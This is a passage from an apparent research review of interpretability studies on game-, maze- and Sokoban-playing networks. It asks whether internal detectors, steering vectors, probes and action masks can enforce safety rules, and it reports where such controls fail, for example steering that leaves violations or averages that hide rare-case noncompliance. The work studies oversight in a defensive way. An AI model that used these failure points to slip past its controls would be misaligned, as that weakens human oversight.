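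The evidence for local rules is weaker for the earlier step, working out which discs have flipped. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, defined a set of flipping rules, each specifying a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end, and matched neurons to them. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and held the others at their average activation. The network should still have flipped the right discs if the rules were sufficient, but it did no better than when he held every neuron at its average, except in later layers, where the matching had left many neurons untouched. Maar called this mild evidence against the heuristics account, and warned that he had tested only one family of rules and that his code might contain a bug.

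Maar found that many attention heads also contribute by copying a disc's colour from earlier moves, giving extra weight to moves that flipped the disc. This simple description correctly predicted 82% of the colours that the attention layers wrote, so he regarded it as only a rough approximation.

In a second post, Wong (2025) traced a head in the 6×6 network that records whether D5 is empty. If someone has played D5, the head reads from that move and writes "not empty". Otherwise it reads from the start of the game and writes "empty". It is unclear what the head adds, since a probe could already identify every empty square almost perfectly after the first attention layer, two layers earlier. The head may be a redundant copy, but Wong did not test this by switching it off.

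In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied another 6×6 network, which had six layers. Zhang examined features from a transcoder rather than single neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the computation of a layer's neurons. Decision trees described 58.1% of the features in the first layer with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the last. With the threshold lowered to 0.90, they described 71% of the last layer's features, but most of those trees were too deep to understand easily. Zhang judged that tracing the complete circuit was currently impossible.

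These studies can show that a particular neuron detects a pattern and that removing it changes certain moves, but they can't establish that a list of detectors is complete while much of the network remains unexplained. Their findings also need not apply to other networks. Lin and colleagues noted that Othello-GPT may be far larger than its task requires, which would leave it room to memorise rules that a smaller network might have to compress. Wong found a similar neuron in a smaller network, which suggests that pattern detectors are not unique to Othello-GPT, but that network was also trained on random Othello games. By contrast, people give language models rules in words, often without an exact list of the cases those rules cover.

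### When many local rules are enough

Many local rules can together compute legal moves correctly. A move in Othello is legal exactly when the board contains at least one of the patterns that permit it. If the detectors cover every such pattern, respond to nothing else and are combined correctly, their output matches the general rule on every board.

A reader commenting on the 2024 post argued that any fast parallel computation would look like this. An ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks. If it performed them all at once, an observer would see many small checks and no obvious algorithm. The reader proposed asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of checks. If so, the list would be a general rule in parallel form.

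A transformer's design makes some repetition hard to avoid. Updating the board one move at a time could take 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Even a general test for "empty, opponent's, own" would have to run separately for every square. Another participant in the discussion thought the network was plausibly already close to the best method its design allows.

Lee and colleagues built a probe whose square vectors reflect the shape of the board, which is some evidence of regularity across squares. But they did not link this structure to how the network computes moves, and the A4 rule, which has no shifted copies, is evidence against such regularity.

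The networks still sometimes predict illegal moves. The top prediction of Wong's first network was illegal only 0.03% of the time overall, but 1.4% of the time at the 27th move. Cao and colleagues had the full-sized network play 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 115 of them contained an illegal move. With 58 sampled moves per game, that is about 0.2% per move. Nobody has shown that missing or faulty detectors cause these errors, although Lin and colleagues suggested looking for errors in rare cases that the heuristics handle badly.

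### Reading or blocking a forbidden move

If legality is spread across many detectors, there may be no single internal signal that a safety system can check. To learn why the network favours a corner move, an engineer might have to examine detectors for 18 patterns and any backups. The final score combines their effects, but it only shows how strongly the network favours the move. If a faulty detector makes an illegal move look legal, the score will be wrong too.

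Blocking a move by editing the network's internals is harder still. Switching off the detectors for one pattern leaves the other patterns and any backup mechanisms in place, and it can affect moves the engineer didn't mean to change. Zhang switched off nine features that recorded an opponent's disc on a particular square. Without that disc, two of the legal moves would have been illegal, yet their combined probability fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The probability of another move, which was illegal on the real board, rose from 0.02% to 7.4%. This was one position in one game, so it is little evidence of how often such edits fail.

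An action mask avoids both problems because it blocks illegal moves at the output, regardless of which detectors supported them. This is easy in Othello, where a short program can list the illegal moves. If nobody can write the rule as a program, an engineer could use the network's own detectors instead, but the mask would then have the same gaps as the detectors. Tests on ordinary games could easily miss gaps that affect only rare boards, while an opponent could search for them deliberately.

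## How one network holds two sets of rules and chooses between them

The Othello and chess networks above each learned a single game. A deployed agent may have to follow different rules in different settings, such as limits on file access that vary by customer. If a network has learned two conflicting sets of rules, a safety rule in one set has an effect only when the network applies that set. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on two versions of Othello at once to study how they choose which rules to apply.

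### Four games on one board

Chawla and colleagues define a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how each move changes the board. They compare ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants.

| Variant | How it differs from Classic |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | A move flips only the two end discs of each trapped line |
| DelFlank | Trapped discs leave the board, the starting discs are more spread out, and a looser test based on neighbouring squares decides which moves are legal |
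| Iago | The rules are the same, but a fixed scrambling changes which symbol stands for which square |

Classic and NoMidFlip play identically until a player traps three or more discs in one line. Suppose White has discs on B1, C1 and D1, Black has one on E1, and Black plays A1. In Classic all three white discs turn black, but in NoMidFlip C1 stays white. If F1 is empty, White can now play there in NoMidFlip, because the black discs on D1 and E1 lie between F1 and C1. In Classic the row has no white disc left, so F1 is illegal unless White would trap black discs along another line.

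Each mixed network had eight layers and learned from 20 million random games of Classic and 20 million of one variant. Nothing in the input named the game, so the network had to infer it from the moves.

Many histories are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip. The best prediction is then an average of the two games' predictions, weighted by how probable each game is. Suppose the games are equally probable, Classic allows eight moves, and NoMidFlip allows the same eight and two more. Each shared move should get 0.5/8 + 0.5/10, or 11.25% of the probability, and each of the other two should get 0.5/10, or 5%. If the next move turns out to be one of the eight, it was 10/8 times as likely under Classic as under NoMidFlip, so the odds of Classic rise by that factor.

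The researchers scored each network against this ideal. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the network did no better than giving every symbol equal probability, and a negative score means it did worse.

### A shared board

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a network that plays two games represents each game's board separately. They trained linear probes on one game and used the probes' directions to edit the network's representation of the board while it played the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with probes trained on the game being played, so the network's later layers must use both games' boards in much the same way.

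Iago is a harder test because the same symbol stands for different squares in the two games. The researchers fitted a single rotation that turned the activations for Classic games into the activations for the same games written in Iago's symbols. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot change a structure's shape. They then gave the network Classic games, rotated its activations at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. When they did this at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9. The rotation worked less well at the eighth layer, especially late in the game, probably because no layers remained to process the result.

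An earlier experiment with relabelled squares seems to conflict with this, but its result doesn't show that the network had learned two unrelated boards. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained networks on Othello games written in two sets of symbols, then tested whether a probe trained on one set could read the board from the other. The probe's accuracy was 0.53 when the sets had no symbols in common and 0.97 when they shared four. However, a probe applied directly would also fail on a rotated copy of the same board.

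Hua and colleagues also found that even when the network's representations of the board matched across two sets of symbols, further training in one set did not improve play in the other. Likewise, training a network to obey a rule under one description might not improve its obedience under another.

The sharing between Classic and NoMidFlip is also incomplete. The more often a square's contents differ between the games, the more the two games' probe directions for that square differ. At layer 8, this frequency accounts for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ, compared with 35% at layer 5. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical, as expected, because a disc never leaves the board in either game.

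### The circuit that selects the rules

Chawla and colleagues next trained a probe to read the probability of each game. The probe did no better than a classifier that saw only the list of moves in layers 1 to 4, but it was about 90% accurate from layer 5 onwards.

A steering vector built from the probe's weights pointed from Classic to NoMidFlip. Adding it at layer 5 made moves that fit NoMidFlip more probable, while adding it at earlier or later layers had little effect. The vector barely changed how accurately a probe could decode the NoMidFlip board. Unlike the original Othello edits, this one mostly preserved the network's representation of the board and changed which rules the network applied, which is closer to what a safety constraint requires.

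To find the components responsible, the researchers set each component's output at the latest move to zero and measured the effect on the game margin at layer 5. The game margin is the probe's score for the correct game minus its score for the other game. In the table, an MLP is a layer's block of neurons, separate from its attention heads.

| Component switched off | Fall in game margin |
|---|---|
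| Layer-4 MLP | 3.97 |
| All layer-5 attention heads | 1.58 |
| Layer-5 head 5 alone | 1.77 |
| Next most important layer-5 head | 0.17 |
| Layer-5 MLP | 1.16 |

The layer-4 MLP detects where the rules conflict. For each square, the researchers took the direction that separates its true contents from its contents in the other game. The MLP's output along that direction averaged 2.16 on squares where the games disagreed and almost zero elsewhere. Head 5 in layer 5 then moves this signal into a direction that later components can use, and the layer-5 MLP adds to it. The figure of 3.97 includes some of the later components' effects, because switching off the layer-4 MLP also leaves head 5 with little signal to move.

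The researchers then steered all three components on histories that were legal in both games. They measured Classic's share of the probability on moves legal in exactly one game. The share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 with steering towards Classic, and 0.01 with steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering head 5 alone had a weaker effect. As a control, they steered the next most important head along its own learned direction, which did not change the share. The effect therefore depends on these particular components rather than on any disturbance at layer 5.

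Steering worked much better in one direction than the other. When the researchers steered towards Classic, 32% of the contested probability remained on moves that only NoMidFlip allows. If Classic were the safety rule, this intervention would reduce violations but not eliminate them.

### Looking for similar switches in language models

Language models also have to choose between the text they are given and what they learned in training when the two conflict. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identified a single direction in one layer that controls this choice. The direction came from a fine-tuned model, but it also worked in other models of the same family without that fine-tuning.

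A direction that can control a choice may still have little influence on the choice the unedited model makes. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with false claims, such as that grass is purple. One version of each prompt stated the claim as definite and the other called it an unverified rumour, which changed how often the model accepted it. They swapped the two versions' values along a direction for authority at eight layers. If each swap had closed the whole gap between the versions, the two effects would have added up to 200%. They added up to 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, so much of the choice depended on something else.

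The direction also transferred poorly. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from those questions about materials.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules that appear only in the prompt, such as "output dog if the number is greater than 5, otherwise cat". They copied activations between prompts in which the truth of the condition and the correct answer pointed to different words. In the middle layers, the copied activations carried information about whether the condition was true. This result met their strict criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

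They found no reusable component that turned the condition into an answer. A set of directions that switched perfectly between "dog" and "cat" had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". A researcher who had tested only the first pair could have mistaken those directions for a general switch. The Othello network learned its two rule systems over millions of games, so its circuit for choosing between them is weak evidence that a model builds a similar circuit for a rule that appears once in its prompt.

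### Rare conflicts and average scores

When Chawla and colleagues switched off the selecting circuit in the Classic–NoMidFlip network, the total probability on legal moves fell only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose 115-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

The second figure is still small because the network can't make this mistake at most positions. When both games allow the same moves, applying the wrong rules causes no error. Suppose that only 5% of positions contain a move that is legal only in the wrong game. An average of 0.0115 across all positions would then mean an average of 0.0115/0.05, or 23%, at those positions. If they made up only 2% of positions, the figure would be 57.5%.

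An agent's record on ordinary tasks can hide the same problem. If an agent's habits match a safety rule 99% of the time, it will appear to comply that often even if it ignores the rule. To find out whether it follows the rule, a tester has to collect cases where the rule and the habits conflict.

Testing each such case once may not be enough either, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

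They also developed a way to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. They steered a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, sampled from it, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, a harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the copy as under the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Steering can therefore help measure how often violations occur even when it is too unreliable to prevent them.

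### When the network drops one set of rules

The network trained on Classic and DelFlank handles the choice differently. Random DelFlank games soon become illegal in Classic. Of the 20 million in the training data, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to be legal in both games at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. A longer history that is legal in both therefore almost certainly comes from a Classic game.

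This follows from the number of moves each game allows. Suppose Classic allowed eight moves at every turn and DelFlank allowed 16. Each move legal in both would be twice as likely under Classic, so after ten such moves the odds would favour Classic by 1,024 (2¹⁰) to one.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in transformers trained on simple and complex random processes. The complex processes could produce any pattern the simple ones could, but the networks still used the simple rule when it was sufficient. The explanation is similar: a more flexible process spreads its probability over more possible sequences.

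On long move histories legal in both games, probes at layer 5 recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. The network seems to select Classic early, after which its representation of the DelFlank board degrades. Part of the gap could come from distribution shift, since the DelFlank probe was trained on ordinary DelFlank games. But steering the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the same probe's accuracy from 67.1% to 77.4%, which suggests that the network had been representing that board less accurately than it could.

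The best layers for steering also changed with the rules. Steering at layer 5, which had worked for NoMidFlip, had essentially no effect on DelFlank. Steering at layers 2 and 3 achieved about 75% of the possible improvement in predicting DelFlank moves early in the game, but only about 30% by move 30. An engineer who tested an intervention on one pair of rules could therefore apply it at the wrong layer for another.

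### A safety rule that seldom applies

A safety rule may apply to very few of the situations an agent meets. For example, an agent that tidies files might almost never encounter records it must keep for a court case. If its network behaved like the Classic–DelFlank one, it might process these records as ordinary files from early on and lose the information that shows the rule applies. A probe in the middle layers might then find no sign of the rule, and steering there might come too late.

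This inference comes from a toy model, and the comparison is imperfect. DelFlank games made up half of the training data, and only the long histories compatible with both games were rare. Favouring Classic on those histories was also correct for the network's task, which was to predict the next move. A safety rule should hold even in improbable cases, but training on prediction alone does little to prepare a network for them. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, used one architecture, and tested only equal mixtures of two games.

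In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) provide more direct evidence about rules with little support in the training data. They trained an 11.5-million-parameter language model on web text in which "he" was more common than "she", and tested whether the model followed a girl's name with "she". Its accuracy reached 94% by step 925 of training, then fell almost to zero, although the data still contained examples supporting the rule. The model still scored 100% after boys' names, where the rule and the more common pronoun agree, and the drop was not visible in its training loss.

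All nine models trained on a collection of simple stories, which supported the rule much more often than the web text did, kept it. Adding supporting examples to the web text, at up to three times their frequency in the stories, did not bring the rule back. The collapse also occurred in small public models but not in those with 410 million parameters, so larger models may be less prone to it. A rule about pronouns is also much simpler than most safety rules. Still, because a model can lose a rule during training, a developer who confirms midway that a model follows one needs to check again at the end.

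The order of training can affect how separately a network handles two rules. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the preceding examples. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout. For others, copying the last symbol made up 90% of the examples at first, and its share gradually fell to 50%.

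All 100 networks with uneven early training learned to handle new examples of both tasks well, but only 22 of the 100 with equal training did. In those 22 networks, both tasks depended on the attention heads in the second layer. Disabling these heads cut average accuracy to 51.9% for copying the first symbol and 42.9% for copying the last. In the networks with uneven early training, disabling them cut accuracy on the first task to 2.06% but left the second at 99.1%.

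When Bruijns and colleagues trained the networks to refuse one of the tasks, those with a shared pathway also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep performing, especially early in that training. The networks with more separate pathways seldom did. Developers might therefore be able to make a safety rule easier to adjust by choosing when training introduces it, but nobody has shown that this works for the conflicting rules of a large language model.

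## Open and blocked passages inside maze-solving networks

In Othello, one disc can make several moves legal or illegal, so an edit aimed at one move tends to affect others. Permissions in a maze are more independent, because each passage joins two neighbouring cells and can be opened or closed without changing any other.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes written as text. The text for each maze lists the connections between cells in random order, then gives the start cell, the target cell and the shortest path between them. A connection is written as "(1,2) <--> (1,3) ;", where each pair of numbers names a cell and the semicolon ends the entry. When tested, the network has to write the path itself, one cell at a time.

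Each entry in the list permits a step between two cells. The list doesn't include walls, so there is a wall between two neighbouring cells whenever they have no entry. Nothing outside the network stops it from writing a path that crosses a wall.

The training mazes had no loops and fitted inside a 7×7 grid. Spies and colleagues studied the best network for each of two ways of encoding the order of the text. One, called Stan, learned a separate vector for each position in the text and solved 96.6% of mazes. The other, called Terry, used a rotary encoding, which represents the distance between symbols, and solved 94.3%.

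### How the networks store a passage

An entry consists of four symbols: a cell, an arrow, another cell and a semicolon. At each semicolon, some attention heads in the first layer read from the two cells, which are one and three places back. All four of Terry's first-layer heads did this, as did three of Stan's eight.

Stan's heads divided the cells like the squares of a chessboard, with one head mostly copying the "white" cells and the other two mostly copying the "black" ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together the heads can copy both ends of any passage.

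Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer. For each passage, they fitted a decision tree that used the features at a semicolon to predict whether the entry described that passage. In Terry, one feature per passage was almost always enough. Stan used two, one specific to the passage and one that appeared for all passages. As a check, they replaced each head's output with its average for entries that did not describe the passage. The passage's features changed when the replaced heads were the ones that seemed to write them.

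### Opening a missing passage

In Terry, feature 250 represents the passage between (1,2) and (1,3). Suppose a maze has a wall there, and the only route from (1,1) to (1,4) goes around it through (1,2), (2,2), (2,3) and (1,3). An edit that opens the passage works as follows:

1. The researcher gives Terry the original list, which has no entry for (1,2) and (1,3), and computes the autoencoder's features after the first layer.
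2. At every semicolon, the researcher sets feature 250 to the highest value it reached in a small sample of mazes. The edit covers all the semicolons because none of them belongs to the missing entry.
3. The autoencoder converts the altered features back into activations, and the remaining five layers run on those.
4. The researcher compares Terry's path with the shortest one in the altered maze, which is (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4).

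The edit succeeds if Terry outputs the shorter path, which crosses a wall in the maze described by its input. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction did not change the networks' behaviour, so the reconstruction alone does not explain the new path. To close a passage, the researcher sets its feature to zero instead.

Spies and colleagues tested 200 examples for each passage, counting only mazes that the network had solved before the edit. In Terry, opening passages worked better than closing them. In Stan, 35% of the attempts to open a passage succeeded, and every attempt to close one failed.

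### Why closing a passage is harder

A safety engineer who wanted to forbid an action in these mazes would need to close a passage, which was the less reliable edit. But Stan's result is not evidence that closing is harder. In a maze without loops, closing a passage on the route cuts off the target, so a useful test has to start with an extra passage. That makes the list of passages longer, and Stan could not solve mazes with lists longer than those in its training data, even without an edit. The problem was the length of the text, since Stan could sometimes use an extra passage when the researchers added it through a feature instead of the text.

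Terry's result is better evidence. Among the networks that Spies and colleagues trained, only those with rotary encodings could handle longer lists, and the comparison left out mazes that Terry had failed to solve before the edit. The researchers suggest that the network may rely more on signs that a passage is present than on the absence of such signs.

Opening a passage was also a larger edit than closing one. It wrote the passage's feature at every semicolon, while closing changed little except at the semicolon of the passage's own entry, because the feature was almost always zero elsewhere. The names of the two cells also stayed in the text, so later layers might have used them again. Terry's result therefore shows that this way of closing passages was less reliable than opening them, but not that every way would be.

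*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of maze-solving network, one that repeatedly updates two streams of activations. Setting one stream to zero for a single step lowered the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with activations from the network's run on another maze lowered that share by 43 to 56 points at every step tested. Wrong information did much more damage than missing information, perhaps because the network can restore what is missing from elsewhere.

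The same study shows that a poorly chosen score can hide broken rules. Zeroing a stream at every step substantially reduced the share of valid paths, but it changed the accuracy of individual cells by less than one percentage point because most output cells only repeat the layout of the maze.

### Why edits with linear probes failed

In an earlier project, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found representations of the walls but could not edit them. They trained a linear probe for each side of each cell, using only the activations at the symbol that marks the start of the path. In the better of the two networks they studied, the probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from an early layer.

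Spies and colleagues report that attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed, and they think Stan's two-feature code explains why. A probe learns one direction for "this passage is open", and that direction may mix the specific feature with the generic one. Subtracting it to close the passage would then also disturb the generic feature, which all the other passages share.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two-feature code comes from Stan, not from the networks in the earlier project. The location of the edit may also matter. The published probes read the symbol at the start of the path, whereas the successful edits were made at the semicolons, where the network first assembles each passage.

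The network with the readable map did not always follow it. On 6×6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths crossed no walls, so at least 15.2% reached the target by crossing a wall. On 7×7 mazes, larger than the dense mazes it had trained on, it still reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its paths were valid.

The project's other network, trained to follow corridors without forks, had no clear linear map, but one of its attention heads attended mostly to cells one step away through an open passage.

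### Changing the goal instead of the walls

Steering can also change where an agent tries to go without changing the passages. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that sees a picture of a maze and was rewarded in training for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 area. When it was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

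In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. This did not work for every location, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

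The researchers also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, while subtracting it did nothing. Adding an influence on the agent is therefore not always easier than removing one. Perhaps visible cheese already has its full effect on the agent, so a stronger signal changes nothing.

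However, weakening a goal does not prohibit any action, so an agent that no longer heads for the cheese may still step on it on the way to the corner. The simulator also stops this agent at walls, so the experiment could not show whether the network alone would keep the agent from moving through them.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found separate mechanisms for goals and legal moves in a network trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. The network receives an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. Its activations contain a direction for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.4% of the intersections, this direction alone was enough to recover exactly which moves the streets allow.

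A separate "goal compass" represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network's success rate on rides starting 18 to 32 moves from the destination fell from 94% to 23%, but 99.5% of its moves were still legal on the street map.

Most of the network's illegal moves came from errors in tracking the taxi's location. In a set of unusually long rides, 8.5% contained an illegal move. The signal for the taxi's true location tended to weaken late in a ride that was still far from its destination, and signals for other intersections could then favour moves that were illegal at the real one. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to be represented by similar directions, so many of these errors did not lead to illegal moves. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. This fix requires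 knowing the taxi's true location, and an engineer with that information and a street map could block illegal moves directly.

They also edited the network's representation of its location by replacing the direction representing one intersection with the direction representing another. The network then chose the move that led from the false location to the destination in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with none before the edit. Like the edits to Othello boards, this edit gives the network false information about its situation but does not close a street.

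### Marking squares as blocked in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It cannot pull them, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the agent's plan for each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both probes could also output "never".

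In the text mazes, a researcher could close a passage only by removing a feature. Here, "never" has its own vector, which a researcher can add to discourage a move. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way to its target. Without an edit, the agent took the short way. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a vector pointing the agent or the box along the long route, until it had set off that way. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

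| Layer edited | Walking: probe vectors | Walking: random vectors | Pushing: probe vectors | Pushing: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results show that the agent uses the plan, but they are weaker evidence that "never" works as a prohibition. The edit also pushed the agent towards the long route, so the table does not show the effect of "never" alone. The label is a forecast of the agent's behaviour, so it covers squares that the agent could enter but has no reason to, as well as walls. Every level also had another route to the goal, so the agent could stay off the marked squares without giving up the goal.

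Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent dropping pushes from its plan that turned out to be impossible, such as one that required it to stand where it could not go. When they added a wall partway through a level, the agent changed its plan to go around it.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a similar network does this. The network stores its plan in channels for the four directions. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At walls and other obstacles, the network writes negative values into the same channels, which keeps impossible moves out of the plan. The weights can also carry these negative values back along a blocked path, erasing it so another can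 replace it. The researchers found the same kind of plan-extending weights in four other training runs.

Editing the box channels directly made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to their use of channels that merely correlate with the plan. The earlier *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that its probe for box directions affected behaviour more than its other probes. These scores measure whether a researcher can substitute one move for another, which is easier than keeping the agent off a square for a whole level.

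An engineer could try to forbid a square by writing negative values for it into the network's plan, as the network does at a wall. This requires a list of forbidden squares, and an action mask using the same list would be more reliable. But a mask acts only when the agent chooses a move, so an agent whose plan runs through a forbidden square could keep trying to enter it. Editing the plan as well might lead the agent to find another route, and the mask would still block the forbidden move if the edit failed.

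## What agents learn about valid actions when a filter removes invalid ones

An action mask can keep an agent off a forbidden square even when the network's planned path crosses it. Designers of game-playing agents often apply the mask throughout training as well, so that the agent doesn't waste time on actions that do nothing. But training with a mask gives the agent little feedback about which actions are invalid, so it may depend on the mask completely.

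### How a mask works

A network gives each action a a score z(a) in the current state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A mask adds a function ν(a), which equals 1 if the action is valid in that state and 0 if it isn't. The probability of each action becomes

π(a) = ν(a)·exp(z(a)) / Σ ν(b)·exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over every action b. Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the unmasked probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second action is invalid, its term disappears and the total falls to 8.389. The probabilities are then 0.881, 0 and 0.119. Programs usually get the same result by replacing the invalid action's score with a huge negative number.

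The mask also changes what the network learns. Most of the agents in this section learn by policy gradients, a trial-and-error training method that makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if worse. Suppose the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the three scores in proportion to 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. With the mask, the proportions are 0.119, 0 and −0.119. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient. But because the score of the second action, the invalid one, doesn't change, the network learns nothing from this step about how to score that action in that state.

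The mask guarantees that the agent never takes an action for which ν is 0, regardless of the network's weights or how unfamiliar the state is. This fully enforces the constraint if ν is correct. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a handwritten ν for Craftax, a survival game with nine floors. It allows "descend" only if the player is standing on a staircase down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Without the monster requirement, the mask would allow attempts that the game ignores, and if the rule mistakenly required 80 kills, the agent might never leave the first floor.

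In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game, the mask also removes steps into lava. The game allows these steps, but they kill the player, so this part of the mask enforces safety rather than validity. The mask blocks unsafe and invalid actions in the same way.

### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

An agent without a mask has to discover invalid actions by trying them. Zabounidis and colleagues showed that the agent can wrongly generalize from these failures to states where the action is valid. An agent that starts far from any staircase will try "descend" in many places where it does nothing, and training lowers the action's score each time. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, this also lowers the score for "descend" on staircases the agent has not yet reached. When it gets to one, it may hardly ever try to go down.

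In the proof, an action's score is the dot product of the state's features and the action's weights. Suppose an ordinary state has features (1, 0) and a staircase has features (0.8, 0.6). When the agent tries "descend" in the ordinary state and fails, training subtracts a multiple of (1, 0) from the weights for "descend". If this lowers the action's score by 0.01 in the ordinary state, it also lowers the score by 0.008 on the staircase.

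The theorem has two conditions:

1. The action is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and worth less there than the best valid action.
2. The features of the unvisited state overlap, on balance, with those of the visited states, as (0.8, 0.6) overlaps with (1, 0).

If both conditions hold throughout and all n actions start out equally probable, the action's probability in the unvisited state is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total fall in its score there. The n appears because the changes to all the scores in a state add up to zero, so the exponentials of the n scores, measured from their common starting value, always add up to at least n.

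Craftax has 43 actions, so each starts with a probability of 1/43, or about 2.3%. After 625 updates of 0.008 each, K is 625 × 0.008 = 5, and the probability of descending is at most e^(−5)/43, or about 0.016%. An agent standing on the staircase would then try to descend at most about once in 6,400 turns.

The bound is exponential in K, which may not grow steadily during training. Each update is proportional to the probability that the agent tries the action in the states it visits, so K grows more slowly as that probability falls. The proof also assumes that the features stay fixed, but a real network changes them as it learns. Only experiments can show how serious the effect is in practice.

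In Craftax, usually only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid at once. When agents trained there without a mask, their probability of descending where it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within the first 50 million frames of a billion-frame run, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. Zabounidis and colleagues found the same pattern in MiniHack Corridor-5, where the agent must pass through a series of rooms. The probability of opening a door fell from 9% to below 0.1%, even when the agent was next to a closed door. In agents trained with a mask, both probabilities stayed at roughly 50% or higher.

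The unmasked agents recovered once they had reached enough staircases to relearn the action, so suppression mainly delayed their learning. By the end of training, the largest network's average return (total reward per game) was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. On Craftax-Classic, it did slightly better without the mask (19.2 versus 18.9).

Designers often try to prevent this kind of collapse with an entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to keep its choices varied. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, the bonus doesn't prevent suppression. It has no direct effect in states the agent hasn't visited, and in visited states it counteracts suppression only after the action has become improbable enough.

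Safety training that relies on penalties could have the same side effect. For example, an agent penalised for deleting protected files might also stop deleting temporary ones, if its network represents the two kinds of file similarly and temporary files rarely appear in training.

### What the network lacks when the mask is gone

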